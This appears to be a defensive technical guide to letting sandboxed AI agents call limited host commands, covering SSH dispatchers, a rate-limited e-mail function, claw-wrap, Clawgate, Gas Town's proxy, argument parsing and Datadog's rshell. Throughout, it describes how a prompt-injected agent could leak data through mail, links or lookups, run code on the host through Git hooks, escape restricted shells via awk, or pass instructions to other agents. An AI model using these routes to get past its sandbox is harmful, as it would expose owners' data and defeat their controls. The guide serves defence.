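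The agent needs no special integration, because the shim is an ordinary command. The vxlabs post uses Pi, a coding agent that comes with only four tools (read, write, edit and bash), according to eWeek's *OpenClaw Success Puts Spotlight on Pi, a Minimalist AI Coding Agent*. Pi can call the shim through bash, which runs shell commands.

The owner can also give several sandboxes different permissions. Each sandbox gets its own key, and each key's line in `authorized_keys` can start the dispatcher with a different name as its argument. remctl, an older system for running selected commands on a server, has a restricted shell that works this way. Since the name comes from a file on the server, a sandbox can't pretend to be another unless it has the other's key. This meets Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that a system reliably identify the source of each request.

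### Why the request must not reach a shell

In a shell, a semicolon ends one command and starts another, and other characters connect commands or insert one command's output into another. If the dispatcher passed the request to a shell, an attacker could add a command to the request, and the server would run it with all the permissions of the dispatcher's account. Checking the first word would not prevent this, because the extra command comes later.

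In the sketch, `shlex.split` breaks text at spaces and respects quotation marks, much as a shell does, but does not run anything. When a Python function then needs to run another program, it can give the operating system a list of separate arguments, again without a shell. *docker lockbox*, the documentation of a container that offers file operations over SSH, describes the same method and explains that characters such as `;` and `|` then become literal arguments.

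The SSH client joins its arguments into a single string with spaces between them, so an argument that contains spaces would arrive as several words. To prevent this, the shim has to quote each argument, and the dispatcher has to split the string by the same quoting rules. Long text is easier to send through standard input, which needs no splitting.

A dispatcher can also refuse suspicious characters before it splits the request. The one in the AI-written guide accepts only letters, digits, spaces and eight punctuation marks. This is a sensible extra check for virtual machine numbers and disk sizes, but it wouldn't work for e-mail, because the @ sign isn't one of the eight and the wrapper would refuse every address.

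According to the same guide, the most common bug in such wrappers is miscounting the words in the request, so that each check is applied to the wrong argument. A Python function with a fixed number of parameters prevents some of these mistakes, because Python raises an error if the request has too many or too few arguments.

Splitting leaves one related problem, argument injection, in which a program treats a caller's value as an option. Options usually begin with a dash, so a function that passes values to another program has to reject any that begin with a dash, or put them where the program cannot read them as options.

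Even with all this in place, OpenSSH still starts every command, including a forced one, through the account's login shell. That shell interprets only the fixed text from `authorized_keys`, but the agent's request is in its environment. In 2014, a flaw called Shellshock made the bash shell run code from environment variables. For this reason, a reader commenting on a post by Kudelski Security (2013) recommends giving the account a simpler login shell. rsync's manual also warns of a potential problem with bash as the login shell. Bash's maintainers fixed Shellshock long ago, but a simpler shell is still an easy precaution.

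### Narrowing an e-mail function

The vxlabs post uses sendmail, the traditional Unix command for sending mail, as an example. The original command can do much more than send mail. Debian's *Restricted sendmail command*, in which Antoine Beaupré documents a forced command he wrote in 2018, lists some of the other operations in one common version, including showing the mail queue, rebuilding the alias database and starting a server process.

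Beaupré's command, rsendmail, lets the holder of an SSH key send mail through the server and do nothing else there. It accepts recipients and three of sendmail's options. He built it for laptops and workstations whose owners want to send mail without storing a password. Sending mail is itself dangerous for an agent that reads untrusted text, so a command for an agent needs tighter limits.

The simplest function accepts any recipient and any text. A prompt-injected agent can use it to send an attacker any file it can read in the sandbox. It can also write to the owner's bank, employer or friends, and these messages will look genuine because they come from the owner's mail server. rsendmail refuses recipients that begin with a dash or contain spaces, which keeps a recipient from being read as a command-line option but doesn't restrict who receives the mail.

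The developer now fixes the recipient by removing the address from the request and writing the owner's address into the function. The function also has to write the message's headers, because Sendmail's `-t` option takes recipients from the headers, and an agent that controlled them could add more recipients. rsendmail permits this option and does not check the headers.

A prompt-injected agent can now write only to the owner, who may already have access to any private data it sends. It can still try to deceive the owner, for example by reporting a failed backup and linking to a fake login page. The link can also leak data. If the agent puts a stolen password in the web address, the attacker's server receives the password when someone opens the link, and some mail services open links automatically to scan them. Images in a formatted message can leak data in the same way, so the function should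 send plain text. The attacker has more options if the mailbox forwards messages or a second AI agent reads them.

The developer next makes the function refuse any message over 2,000 characters. The function should stop reading at the limit, because a huge message could otherwise use up the server's memory. The agent can still send a large file by splitting it across many messages, and a password, a private key or a convincing false warning fits in one.

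Finally, the developer limits the agent to five messages an hour. The agent can then send at most 10,000 characters an hour, or 240,000 a day, about as much text as a short novel. The function has to keep the count in a file on the server, because OpenSSH starts a new process for each connection and anything in the function's memory disappears when the call ends. It also has to lock the file, or two simultaneous calls could both be accepted as the fifth message.

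A prompt-injected agent can still send the owner five false messages in an hour, and one may be enough to mislead the owner. It can also use up the hourly limit to block a genuine warning.

The finished function could look like this, where `use_quota` is a helper that keeps the count in the locked file:

```python
def sendmail():
    text = sys.stdin.read(2001)
    if len(text) > 2000:
        sys.exit("refused: message too long")
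    if not use_quota("sendmail", per_hour=5):
        sys.exit("refused: hourly limit reached")
    mail = EmailMessage()
    mail["To"] = "owner@example.org"
    mail["Subject"] = "Message from the agent"
    mail.set_content(text)
    subprocess.run(["/usr/sbin/sendmail", "-oi", "owner@example.org"],
                   input=mail.as_bytes(), check=True)
    print("sent")
```

Fixing the recipient removes far more risk than the other two limits, which mainly reduce how much the agent can send. It also reduces the agent's usefulness the most, since the agent can no longer answer a customer or write to a colleague. If a task requires that, the developer could keep a short list of permitted addresses on the server, or have the owner approve each message to anyone else.

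### Data in both directions

The finished function returns only "sent" or an error, so an attacker can hardly use its output to influence the model. But many useful functions have to return text from elsewhere. Suppose the owner adds an `inbox` function that returns the ten latest messages for the agent to summarise. Anyone who knows the owner's address can now put text into the model's input, including a prompt injection. The dispatcher can't prevent this by checking the request, because the injection arrives in the response to a legitimate request.

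`inbox` also brings private mail into the sandbox. If the agent also had the first version of `sendmail`, an attacker could email the owner instructions to forward the rest of the inbox, and the agent could follow them with two permitted calls. The developer has to consider what the functions can do together, because each may have seemed reasonable when it was added. Fixing the recipient stops the attacker from receiving the mail this way, but the agent may have other ways to send data out, such as a web connection or GitHub comments.

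A read-only function can also send data out, because its arguments may leave the server. If a function looks up a phrase on an outside website, the website's operator receives the phrase, so a prompt-injected agent could leak a password by looking it up.

The best way to reduce these risks is for functions to return less. If the agent only needs to know whether there is new mail, `inbox` can return the number of unread messages, which gives an attacker almost no way to insert instructions. If the task is to summarise the mail, the function has to return the text. It could mark that text as untrusted, but the model might ignore the mark, just as it might ignore a written rule.

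Error messages need the same care. When a Python function fails unexpectedly, Python prints details such as file paths, and SSH sends them back to the sandbox. The dispatcher can instead write these details to a log on the server and return a short fixed message. The AI-written guide recommends logging every call, whether the wrapper allowed or refused it. Because this log is outside the sandbox, the agent can't alter it unless a permitted function can write to it.

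### The cost of purpose-built functions

Somebody has to write and maintain every function. rsendmail does little more than send mail, but its Debian package contains 295 lines of Python. Some of that code exists because other programs expect the original sendmail. For example, the mail server Postfix can't interpret the exit code SSH returns when a connection fails, so Beaupré wrote a second script for the client side.

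The developer of *ssh-forcecommand*, a small script that limited a key to a fixed set of commands, has ended the project and will not fix security flaws in it. A home server owner who writes a dispatcher takes on responsibility for fixing such flaws. The AI-written guide calls for a review of every addition to the allowlist and advises testing the requests that the wrapper should refuse before those it should accept. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for allowlists applies here too, since people may not notice a request that wrongly succeeds.

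Pattern matching takes less work. The vxlabs post mentions restricted-ssh-commands as an alternative. According to Debian's *restricted-ssh-commands*, the tool compares each request with patterns from a configuration file and runs the request if one matches. If the file is missing or has no patterns, the tool refuses everything. Blax Software's *docker-bastion* (2026), a container that gives agents and build systems limited access to commands, can allow either one fixed command or a list of permitted patterns.

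Patterns don't require anyone to write a function, but each pattern has to match every safe form of a command and no unsafe one. Claude Code's rules for shell commands have the same difficulty. A pattern could require the owner's address in a mail request, but it can't count how many messages the agent has sent in the last hour or write the headers. A developer who needs either of those has to write code.

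Purpose-built functions are also harder for the agent to use. A language model's training data contains many examples of sendmail and Git, but none of a command that the owner wrote last week, so the agent may guess at arguments that don't exist. vxlabs' dispatcher helps by letting the agent list the available commands when it needs them. The descriptions therefore don't take up space in every request to the model, as a long written allowlist would. Clear refusals such as "refused: message too long" also help.

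For a home server with a few simple operations, this is a small drawback in exchange for tight control over what the agent can do. The drawback is much larger for a tool like Git, where a coding agent may need dozens of subcommands with many options, so some wrappers keep the original tool's syntax.

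## Running the real tool on the host for a sandboxed agent

Some developers let the agent type a tool's usual command in the sandbox, while a wrapper runs the original program on the host. The wrapper passes the arguments to the program and returns the output to the agent. This keeps the tool's original syntax and avoids writing a function for every operation. The developer mainly has to decide which arguments the wrapper should accept.

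### One call through claw-wrap

dedene's *claw-wrap* relays commands from a sandbox made with Firejail, a Linux program that limits which files and other resources a process can reach. One executable serves as both the shim in the sandbox and the wrapper on the host. Suppose the agent wants to list some e-mails with gog, a command-line client for Gmail and other Google services. The call `gog gmail list` takes this route:

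1. The agent's runtime starts `gog`. In the sandbox this is a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file, in this case the claw-wrap executable. The name of the link tells the executable which tool to request.
2. The shim reads a secret from a file and uses it to sign the request, including the current time. The signature is an HMAC, a short code that a program calculates from a message and a secret. Without the secret, nobody can calculate the right code for a new message.
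3. The shim sends the request through a Unix socket, a connection point for processes on the same machine. The socket appears as a file, so the sandbox needs no network access to use it.
4. The wrapper calculates the HMAC again with the same secret and refuses the request if the codes differ. It also refuses requests that are more than five seconds old or come from the wrong user account.
5. The wrapper compares the arguments with a list of patterns for dangerous operations and refuses the request if any pattern matches.
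6. The wrapper fetches the credential from pass, a password manager that keeps passwords in encrypted files, and starts the real gog with the credential in an environment variable.
7. While gog runs, the wrapper streams its output to the shim, which hands it to the agent's runtime.

If a tool expects its credential in a configuration file, claw-wrap can supply that file. The owner lists the tools, their credentials and the blocked patterns in a host file that Firejail hides from the sandbox, so the agent can't edit the rules.

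### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves only that the sender had the secret. The shim must be able to read the secret, and other processes in the sandbox that run under the same account can read it too. A test script or a newly installed package can therefore also produce a valid signature.

Checking the user account doesn't separate these processes either, because they share one. The check may not distinguish the sandbox from the user's other programs, since Firejail normally runs programs under the account of the user who started it. The check does keep out other accounts on the machine.

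The five-second limit makes it harder to copy a valid request and send it again later. But a process that can read the secret can sign a new request at any time instead.

The Unix socket also adds some protection because it accepts connections only from the same machine, so an attacker who copies the secret to another computer can't use it there. By contrast, the SSH key in the previous section works from any machine that can reach the server, unless the owner restricts it.

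Even if only the agent could sign requests, a prompt injection could still lead it to send a harmful one. The wrapper therefore has to treat every request as if an attacker had written it, and only the argument check in step 5 limits what the tool does.

That check also has to protect the credential, because the real tool receives the credential in its environment and the wrapper sends everything the tool prints back to the sandbox. According to dedene, credentials never enter the sandbox, but that depends on the check. An owner who wraps gh, for example, has to block its command for printing the token. Removing the token from the output would be a useful second check, but it would miss a token that the tool had encoded or split across lines.

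### Permission by program name

nyflyer's *Clawgate* has a simpler rule. Its configuration contains an allowlist of program names, and by default the only name on it is gog. If the agent requests `rm`, Clawgate refuses. If it requests gog, Clawgate runs it with whatever arguments the agent supplied.

The agent can then use everything gog offers, including searching and sending mail, so a prompt injection could leak private messages. In a table of attacks, nyflyer claims full protection against three ways of stealing a credential but rates protection against abuse of allowed commands as "Partial", with rate limiting as the only measure.

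Clawgate receives requests over HTTP, and its access token is optional. Without a token, any process that can connect to Clawgate can use the owner's account. By default, Clawgate also listens on all the host's network interfaces, so other computers on the same network may be able to connect unless a firewall blocks them. It is safer to set a token and restrict the address Clawgate listens on, although processes in the sandbox can also read the token.

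Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* also grants a permission by name. It adds gh to a list of excluded commands, which run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Sandboxed commands then can't read the file that holds gh's token, but gh can. This stores the token safely, but any limit on what gh does with it has to come from another rule.

A program's name is too coarse a permission because the same program can have harmless and destructive operations. The GitHub example from the first section shows how much a rule permits at each level of detail:

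| What the rule names | What a prompt-injected agent could still do |
|---|---|
| The program, `gh` | Merge pull requests, delete issues or print the token |
| The program and its first subcommand, `gh issue` | Close, delete or transfer issues |
| The full subcommand, `gh issue comment` | Delete the account's last comment or comment in another repository |
| The full subcommand with an issue number and no options | Post false or private text in one repository |

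The token's own permissions may rule out some of these actions. In the last row, the wrapper chooses the repository itself.

### Gas Town's lists of subcommands

Gas Town (2026) is a program that coordinates many coding agents on the same projects. Its worker agents are called polecats, and a project with its agents is called a rig. Agents coordinate with two commands. `gt` handles messages and assignments, and `bd` manages a list of issues.

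Gas Town's *Sandboxed Polecat Execution (exitbox + daytona)*, a design proposal from March 2026, explains why Gas Town needed a wrapper. At the time, every polecat ran directly on the host under the user's own account, so a manipulated polecat could read files outside its project or call `gt` under another agent's name. Moving polecats into containers would block access to those files, but the polecats would still need `gt` and `bd`, whose data is on the host.

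The proposal was to relay the original commands so that new subcommands and options would work without changes to the proxy. The host would also run the same code for sandboxed and local agents, so the commands could not behave differently between them. Gas Town's *gt-proxy-server and gt-proxy-client* documents the resulting pair of programs. The client is the shim, which takes the names `gt` and `bd` in the container, and the server is the wrapper.

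The server accepts these subcommands by default:

| Program | Accepted subcommands |
|---|---|
| `gt` | convoy, done, handoff, hook, mail, mol, nudge, prime, sling, status, version |
| `bd` | blocked, close, create, dep, doctor, export, list, prime, ready, show, stats, update |

If the first word after the program's name isn't on the allowlist, the server refuses the request. The default list leaves out `gt config`, which can change the command that starts an agent. It also leaves out `gt escalate`, which Gas Town's agents are supposed to use when they get stuck. Allowlists commonly block commands that agents need, but somebody will probably notice this omission soon.

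A running server may use a different list, however, because at startup it queries the installed `gt` program for safe subcommands and replaces the built-in list with any non-empty result. Gas Town presents this as a convenience, since upgrading `gt` adds new subcommands to the list without a configuration change. An upgrade can therefore also widen the agents' permissions without the administrator's review, which the administrator can prevent by setting the list explicitly.

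The server is also permissive when rules are missing. If an administrator allows another program but gives it no list, the server accepts all of that program's subcommands. The SSH tool restricted-ssh-commands has a safer default, since it refuses everything if its configuration is missing.

The list also doesn't restrict options or anything else after the first word. A rule for `gt mail` allows every mail operation, and if an upgrade adds an option to an accepted subcommand, the server will accept it. New options therefore work automatically, as the proposal promises, but this weakens security.

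Two accepted subcommands let one agent influence another. `gt sling` assigns it work, and `gt nudge` types text into its session. A prompt-injected polecat in a container might use them to pass instructions to an agent that runs directly on the host. Uppala's proxy had a similar limit, since its guarantee assumed an agent could not hand its task to another agent with broader permissions.

Gas Town is stricter about identity. Each polecat has its own certificate and private key, and the server accepts only connections with a valid certificate. The server takes the polecat's name from the certificate and adds it to the command as an option that the polecat can't override. A polecat therefore can't write mail in another polecat's name unless it gets that polecat's key. As with claw-wrap's secret, any process in the container that can read the key can use it.

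Gas Town also lets an administrator revoke a certificate, but the server keeps the revocation list only in memory and loses it on a restart. Certificates last 30 days by default, rather than the 24 hours originally proposed, so a stolen key whose certificate was revoked could work again after a restart and stay usable for weeks. Storing the list on disk would preserve revocations across restarts, and shorter certificate lifetimes would limit how long a stolen key could be used.

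The service that issues certificates accepts requests without a certificate and relies on being reachable only from the host. An administrator has to make sure that no sandbox can reach it.

Each polecat can make up to ten requests a second, or 36,000 an hour. This limit protects the host from overload but would hardly slow an attacker who wants to send a few false messages. A limit for each subcommand, like the five e-mails an hour in the previous section, would restrict such an attacker more.

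If any of the variables for the server's address, the certificate and the key is unset, the client falls back to running a real copy of `gt` in its own environment, so the same file can serve agents inside and outside a sandbox. The fallback doesn't weaken the server, because a process in the container could start that copy anyway. But it is safe only if the container holds no credentials or data that the copy could use.

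According to Gas Town, the proxy doesn't control the rest of the container. A container with a shared folder can read the files there directly, and one with open network access can contact GitHub without the proxy. The administrator has to close those routes separately.

### Patterns and word order

claw-wrap's rules can cover options as well as subcommands, because each pattern can match any part of the arguments. The example in dedene's README blocks `delete\s+--force`, which means the word "delete", then one or more spaces, then "--force". A pattern that spans two arguments can only work if the wrapper joins the arguments into one line of text before it looks for a match.

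Many programs accept options before or after other arguments, so the same operation can appear in more than one order. The pattern handles only one of them:

| Request | The pattern | A rule on parsed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `myapp delete --force report` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `myapp delete report --force` | Accepts | Refuses |
| `myapp note "never use delete --force"` | Refuses | Accepts |

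In the second request, the report's name separates the two words. In the third, the agent is only trying to save a note, but the joined line no longer shows that the words belong to one piece of text. The parsed rule in the last column permits notes and ordinary deletions but not the force option.

A broader pattern could match any text between "delete" and "--force". It would catch the second request but refuse even more requests that are harmless, and it would still miss a short form of the same option, such as `-f`. A denylist has to cover every form the program accepts, and an upgrade can add new ones.

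In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often denylists have gaps of this kind. They collected 1,709 command denylists for AI agents, containing 13,332 rules in total, from projects on GitHub. For each list, a language model suggested operations that the list seemed meant to block and other commands that would have the same effect. A program then ran the suggestions in a sandbox and compared the results.

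Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to block everything they seemed meant to block. Completing a list would take an average of 217 more commands. Chen and Lin found that lists are incomplete mainly because their writers overlook less familiar commands and leave out commands that have many legitimate uses but can also do harm.

These numbers don't transfer directly to claw-wrap. The lists in the study cover every command on a computer, whereas a claw-wrap pattern covers one tool, which has far fewer ways to do the same thing. The study also infers each author's aim from what the list blocks, so it may count a list as a failure when the author only wanted to prevent the most common accidents. It tested only file operations. But a gap in claw-wrap's list may allow more damage, because the tool runs on the host with a real credential.

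### Rules on parsed arguments

A parser divides a request into the subcommand, the options and their values, so the wrapper can check each part separately, regardless of order. The wrapper can also use an allowlist to refuse any option the developer hasn't considered.

fohte's runok shows how such rules can look. The rule `git [-C *] commit *` accepts a commit with or without the `-C` option in front, and the order of options doesn't matter. When runok refuses a command, it can also suggest an alternative. runok runs in the agent's own environment, but a wrapper on the host could match commands in the same way.

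On the host, however, that rule would be too broad. `-C` tells Git to work in another folder, and the star accepts any folder. In the agent's environment, this gives access only to folders the agent can already reach, but on the host it could select any repository that the wrapper's account can open. A wrapper's rules therefore have to restrict option values as well as option names.

The parser also has to agree with the tool about which options take a value. Git treats the word after `-C` as a folder, so the subcommand comes one word later. If the wrapper's parser doesn't know this, it will check the wrong word. It is safer for the wrapper to build a new command from the values it has checked instead of passing on the agent's arguments. For a comment on a GitHub issue, the code could look like this:

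```python
def build_comment(args):
    if len(args) != 3 or args[:2] != ["issue", "comment"]:
        raise ValueError("only 'issue comment NUMBER' is available")
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,9}", args[2]):
        raise ValueError("the issue must be a number")
    return ["/usr/bin/gh", "issue", "comment", args[2],
            "--repo", "example/project", "--body-file", "-"]
```

The agent can type `gh issue comment 12` and send the comment text through standard input. It can't add an option, because the function accepts exactly three words after `gh` and the third must be a number. The function then adds the repository and the option that makes `gh` read the text from standard input.

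A rule like this is almost a purpose-built function like those in the previous section. It differs mainly in that the agent uses syntax it already knows. A developer must write twenty such rules to support twenty subcommands, so relaying commands with careful checks saves much less work than it was supposed to.

Like the SSH dispatcher, the wrapper should start the new command as a list of arguments, without a shell. The command then stays the same between the check and the execution, according to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents.

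A parser may also find no command at all, for example because it can't parse the input. A program that approves a request when every command found in it is permitted would then approve the request, because the parser found no forbidden command. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* requires programs to refuse in this case.

### command_filter and the place of the agent

*agent-shell-tools*, a collection published in Google's GitHub account in April 2026 but not an officially supported Google product, includes host-side rules as one part of a larger set-up. One component, sandbox, gives the agent a container in which it can run anything but cannot access the host's credentials or change the host's files. Another, command_filter, has its own rule language for commands that run on the host. It is meant to give the agent a few specific abilities of a command-line tool that uses the user's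 existing credentials.

The collection supports two arrangements. In the first, the whole agent runs in the sandbox, including the program that calls the model. The agent can run any command there, and command_filter controls which commands it may also run on the host. Claw-wrap and Gas Town use the same arrangement.

In the second arrangement, the agent's program runs on the host and sends commands to a small server in the sandbox through a Unix socket. Commands that run in the sandbox don't need command_filter, but command_filter can still control any commands the agent runs on the host.

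The second arrangement keeps the agent's settings and its key for the model away from the code it runs. But *agent-shell-tools* leaves file access to the agent's own tools, which in this arrangement run on the host. If nothing else restricts those tools, a prompt-injected agent could use them to read a credential or edit the rules without running a command. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit file access in the agent's program or the operating system. When the agent runs inside the sandbox, the container also limits its file tools.

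### Files the agent writes and the host tool reads

Checking the arguments isn't enough if the tool also takes instructions from files. Suppose a developer shares a project folder between the sandbox and the host, so that the agent's changes appear in an editor straight away, and adds a wrapper that runs `git status` and `git commit` in that folder on the host. The wrapper doesn't let the agent choose any options.

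When Git runs on the host, it reads the repository's settings and hooks from the `.git` folder, and both can make it start other programs. An agent that can write to `.git` can therefore use a permitted Git command to run its own code on the host with the wrapper's authority. This is another confused deputy, except that the agent supplies its instructions through a file instead of an argument.

Docker's *Workspace trust* lists many other files that can run code when a developer uses a project, including build files, automated test scripts and code editor task settings. Docker's sandboxes share the workspace with the host by default, and the agent can change anything in it without asking. Docker advises developers to treat the agent's changes like a pull request from a stranger and review them before committing, building or opening the project.

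Hooks are easy to miss in such a review because Git stores them inside `.git`, and `git diff` doesn't show changes there. Putting the agent on a separate branch doesn't help either, because the sandbox still has access to the whole repository.

A wrapper makes the problem worse because the agent doesn't have to wait for someone to open the project or make a commit. It can change a file and then ask the wrapper to run the tool that reads it, before the developer has a chance to review the change.

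Coding agents have had this flaw in their own Git calls. The security vendor grith describes CVE-2026-19592, a vulnerability in OpenAI's Codex. Attackers could run their code through a helper program that, in OpenAI's words, "runs outside Codex's command sandbox and without a user-approval prompt". The flaw affected versions 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 of the command-line program, and OpenAI fixed it in 0.131.0.

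A file can also redirect a tool without running any code. gh normally gets the name of the GitHub repository from the settings of the Git repository in the current folder. If the agent can edit those settings, a permitted comment may end up in the wrong repository. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could similarly change a web address in a settings file in the home directory so that a tool sends sensitive data to the attacker's server.

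### Keeping the agent's files away from the host tool

The best defence is to keep the host tool from using the shared folder at all. To comment on a GitHub issue, gh needs only the repository name, the issue number and the comment text, so it can run in an empty folder on the host. If a task needs a file, the shim can send the file's contents. Gas Town gives each container its own copy of the repository and exchanges commits through Git's network protocol, which doesn't transfer hooks or repository settings.

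Some tools need the shared folder, and for those the developer can make the folder's settings and hooks read-only for the sandbox. NVIDIA considers this mandatory for the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. It says that only a person editing those files directly should be able to change them, and that the agent should not be able to change them even with the user's approval. Read-only access does not remove harmful settings that were already in a repository when the developer downloaded it.

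The wrapper can also override dangerous settings each time it starts the tool. According to grith, Claude Code does this for its own Git calls by pointing Git to an empty location for hooks and clearing a setting that can name a program for monitoring files. This protects against harmful settings from any source, but because it is a denylist, it misses any setting that the developer doesn't know about or that a later version of Git adds.

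Many tools also read options, file locations and the names of helper programs from environment variables. A wrapper that copies variables from the request gives the agent control over all of these. Gas Town's server starts each command with only `HOME` and `PATH`, so it doesn't pass on any tokens in its own environment. claw-wrap lets the owner fix certain variables so that the agent can't change them, but this protects only the variables the owner thought of. It is safer to start with an empty environment and add what the tool needs.

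Gas Town's two variables, `HOME` and `PATH`, still matter. Programs look in `HOME` for the user's settings and often saved credentials, so it should point to a folder that contains only what the tool needs and that the agent can't write to. `PATH` lists the folders to search for programs, and NVIDIA warns that an attacker could put a malicious program with a familiar name in one of them. Gas Town's server looks up the location of each permitted program once, at startup, so a program that appears in another folder later won't take its place. An attacker could still succeed by overwriting the original file, so the agent must not be able to write to that file's folder either.

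The wrapper should also choose the working directory, the folder in which the tool starts. Many programs look for settings there and in the folders above it. If the agent could choose the folder in its request, it could create one with its own settings and start the tool there. Using a fixed folder outside the workspace prevents this, although a tool such as Git still needs some way to find the repository.

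Finally, the wrapper can run the tool under a separate account on the host. NVIDIA recommends this, where possible, for programs that an agent's tools start. If the agent's code does run on the host under that account, it can't read the developer's SSH keys, browser data or other projects, as long as the file permissions are right. It can still read the credential the wrapper gave the tool, so each tool should have its own account and a token with as few permissions as the service allows.

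None of these measures makes it safe to run a project's build or tests on the host, so those should run in the sandbox. The agent's job is to edit the code that those commands run, so the developer can't make that code read-only, and checking the commands' arguments won't reveal what the code does.

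## A shell rebuilt with only read-only commands: Datadog's rshell

A wrapper that runs a real tool has to control the tool's options, settings files and environment variables. Datadog, which sells server monitoring software, avoids much of this work with rshell, a shell it wrote for AI agents that has its own versions of about forty common commands instead of running the real tools. It left out the features that change files or start other programs.

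Datadog documents the shell in *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, a guide to version 7.86 of the Datadog Agent. The Datadog Agent is a monitoring program that customers install on their servers, not a language model. Datadog wrote rshell in Go and built it into the Private Action Runner, a program on the customer's server that carries out requests from Datadog. For each command, the runner calls a Go function inside its own process, without starting bash or any other program on the server.

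### A request from a remote AI agent

The AI agent doesn't have to run in a sandbox on the server it is investigating. According to Datadog's sign-up page for the feature, Claude Code, Codex and Datadog's own Bits AI can use rshell from a developer's laptop. rshell limits what the agent can do on the server, but not what it can do on the computer where it runs.

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a web shop is failing. The agent's request to look at the shop's server takes this route:

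1. The model outputs a tool call with the server's name and a shell command. The agent's program makes the call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
2. Datadog's backend, the company's own servers, receives the call and forwards it to the Private Action Runner on the customer's server.
3. Inside the runner, rshell parses the command, checks it and carries it out.
4. The runner returns the output to the backend, which passes it to the agent's program. From there it enters the model's input.

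According to Datadog's list of MCP tools, the user needs two Datadog permissions to make such a call. Datadog still offers the feature only as a preview. The agent doesn't need an SSH key or an account on the server, and if it has either, it can bypass rshell.

### Side effects of ordinary read commands

Administrators use commands such as `find`, `awk` and `sort` mainly to inspect files and data, but the ordinary versions can do much more. `awk`, for example, is a text-processing language whose programs can start other programs. The security vendor Elastic publishes a rule, *Linux Restricted Shell Breakout via awk Commands*, to detect attackers who use this to escape a restricted shell. `sort` can write its result to a file, according to *SORT(1P)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, and GNU's version can also run a program the caller chooses to compress its temporary files.

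An allowlist that permitted these three programs by name would therefore let an agent delete files and run other code. The table compares some ordinary commands with Datadog's versions:

| Command | What the ordinary version can also do | What rshell removes |
|---|---|---|
| `find` (searches for files) | Delete the files it finds, run any program on them, write results to a file | Deletion and file output; it can run only permitted rshell commands |
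| `awk` (processes text) | Run shell commands, write files, exchange data with other programs | `system()`, `getline`, pipes to commands and file output |
| `sed` (edits text) | Change files in place, write to other files and, in GNU's version, run shell commands | In-place editing, script files, and the editing commands that run programs or read and write other files |
| `sort` (sorts lines) | Write to a named file, choose where temporary files go, run a compression program | All three options |
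| `xargs` (builds commands from its input) | Run any program with arguments taken from the input | Everything except permitted rshell commands |
| `tail` (prints the end of a file) | Keep running and print new lines as they arrive | The option to follow a file |
| `ps` (lists processes) | Show each process's arguments and environment variables, which may contain passwords | All access to arguments and environment variables |

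Datadog restricts `tail` and `ps` even though neither has side effects on files. Following a file with `tail` could occupy the runner indefinitely, because the command doesn't end by itself. `ps` could reveal a password that an administrator had typed as an argument to another program. Datadog's *rshell* (2026), the README for version 0.0.22 of the shell, explains that `ps` shows only the name of each program for this reason. This makes `ps` less useful, since an agent that sees ten Python processes can't tell which script each one is running.

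`find` shows most clearly why Datadog rewrote the commands. The *Security* page for bfs, another program that accepts the same commands as `find`, warns that untrusted input should never supply any part of the command line except file paths. rshell accepts the whole command line from an agent that an attacker may be influencing. This is reasonable only because Datadog's version of `find` lacks the dangerous actions.

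Datadog kept the `-exec` option, which runs a command on every file that `find` matches. In rshell, that command must be another one that rshell permits. An agent can therefore search each file with `grep` but can't delete the files with `rm`, because Datadog hasn't written an `rm` for rshell.

rshell's `xargs` works the same way. Void Linux's *xargs(1P, 1p)* warns that nobody can use the original securely on a shared system, because another user can change the files after one command lists them and before `xargs` acts on them. Someone could still mislead an agent this way in rshell, but the command that `xargs` starts can only read, and rshell checks its file access separately.

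The only risk from some of the removed features is wasted processing time. According to Datadog's documentation for *find* (2026), rshell's `find` blocks searches by regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns, because some patterns can take extremely long to match. `grep` and `sed` need regular expressions, so Datadog's versions use RE2, an engine whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

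Rewriting a command also avoids disagreements between two parsers, because the same rshell code interprets an option and carries it out. If GNU adds another file-writing option to `sort`, rshell won't support it unless a Datadog developer implements it, just as an allowlist blocks anything that isn't on it.

### Limits that apply to every command

rshell runs only the commands on an allowlist. Datadog's backend controls this list separately for each version of the Datadog Agent. It also has a switch for each command, so Datadog can disable `awk` everywhere at once if someone finds a flaw in it.

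A second allowlist names the directories that commands may read. The backend supplies this list too, but the server's owner can narrow both lists in the Datadog Agent's settings file. For the web shop, the settings could look like this:

```yaml
private_action_runner:
  restricted_shell:
    allowed_paths:
      - /var/log/shop/
    allowed_commands:
      - rshell:find
      - rshell:grep
      - rshell:cut
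      - rshell:sort
```

rshell starts with no environment variables from the server, so an agent can't print a token that an administrator stored in one. Programs embedding rshell can pass in chosen variables, and they should leave out secrets.

Commands can send output to the next command or back to the agent, but not to a file. The only exception is `/dev/null`, a special file that discards everything written to it. Scripts often use it to hide error messages.

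The shell also supports command substitution, which inserts one command's output into another command or a variable. rshell limits this output to 1 MiB, about a million characters, because it has to hold the text in memory. Developers who embed rshell in a program can also set a time limit for a whole script.

### One search through a log

Each line in the shop's logs starts with the date, the time and the name of a component, such as "payments". The agent wants to know which components have reported errors, so it sends this command:

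```
find /var/log/shop -name '*.log' -mmin -60 -exec grep -h ERROR {} \; 2>/dev/null | cut -d ' ' -f 3 | sort -u
```

`find` looks for log files that changed in the last hour, and `grep` picks out their error lines. `cut` keeps the third word of each line, and `sort` lists every component once. The restrictions apply as follows:

1. Before anything runs, rshell parses the text and refuses it if it contains a blocked shell feature.
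2. rshell finds `find` on the command allowlist. The search can proceed because the owner has permitted `/var/log/shop`.
3. For each file, `-exec` asks rshell to run `grep`, which must also be on the list. `grep` can open the file only because it lies in a permitted directory.
4. rshell accepts `2>/dev/null`, which hides error messages. It would refuse the name of an ordinary file there.
5. `cut` and `sort` must be on the command allowlist too. They read from the previous command instead of opening a file, so the path allowlist doesn't matter for them.

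rshell would block the agent from saving the list with `sort -o` or `> errors.txt`, and from searching the owner's home directory. If the agent used command substitution to store the search result in a variable, the 1 MiB limit would apply.

None of these checks depends on what the log lines contain, so the agent could leave out `cut` and receive the complete error lines, including any customer names or passwords the shop's software had written there.

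### Disclosure through reading

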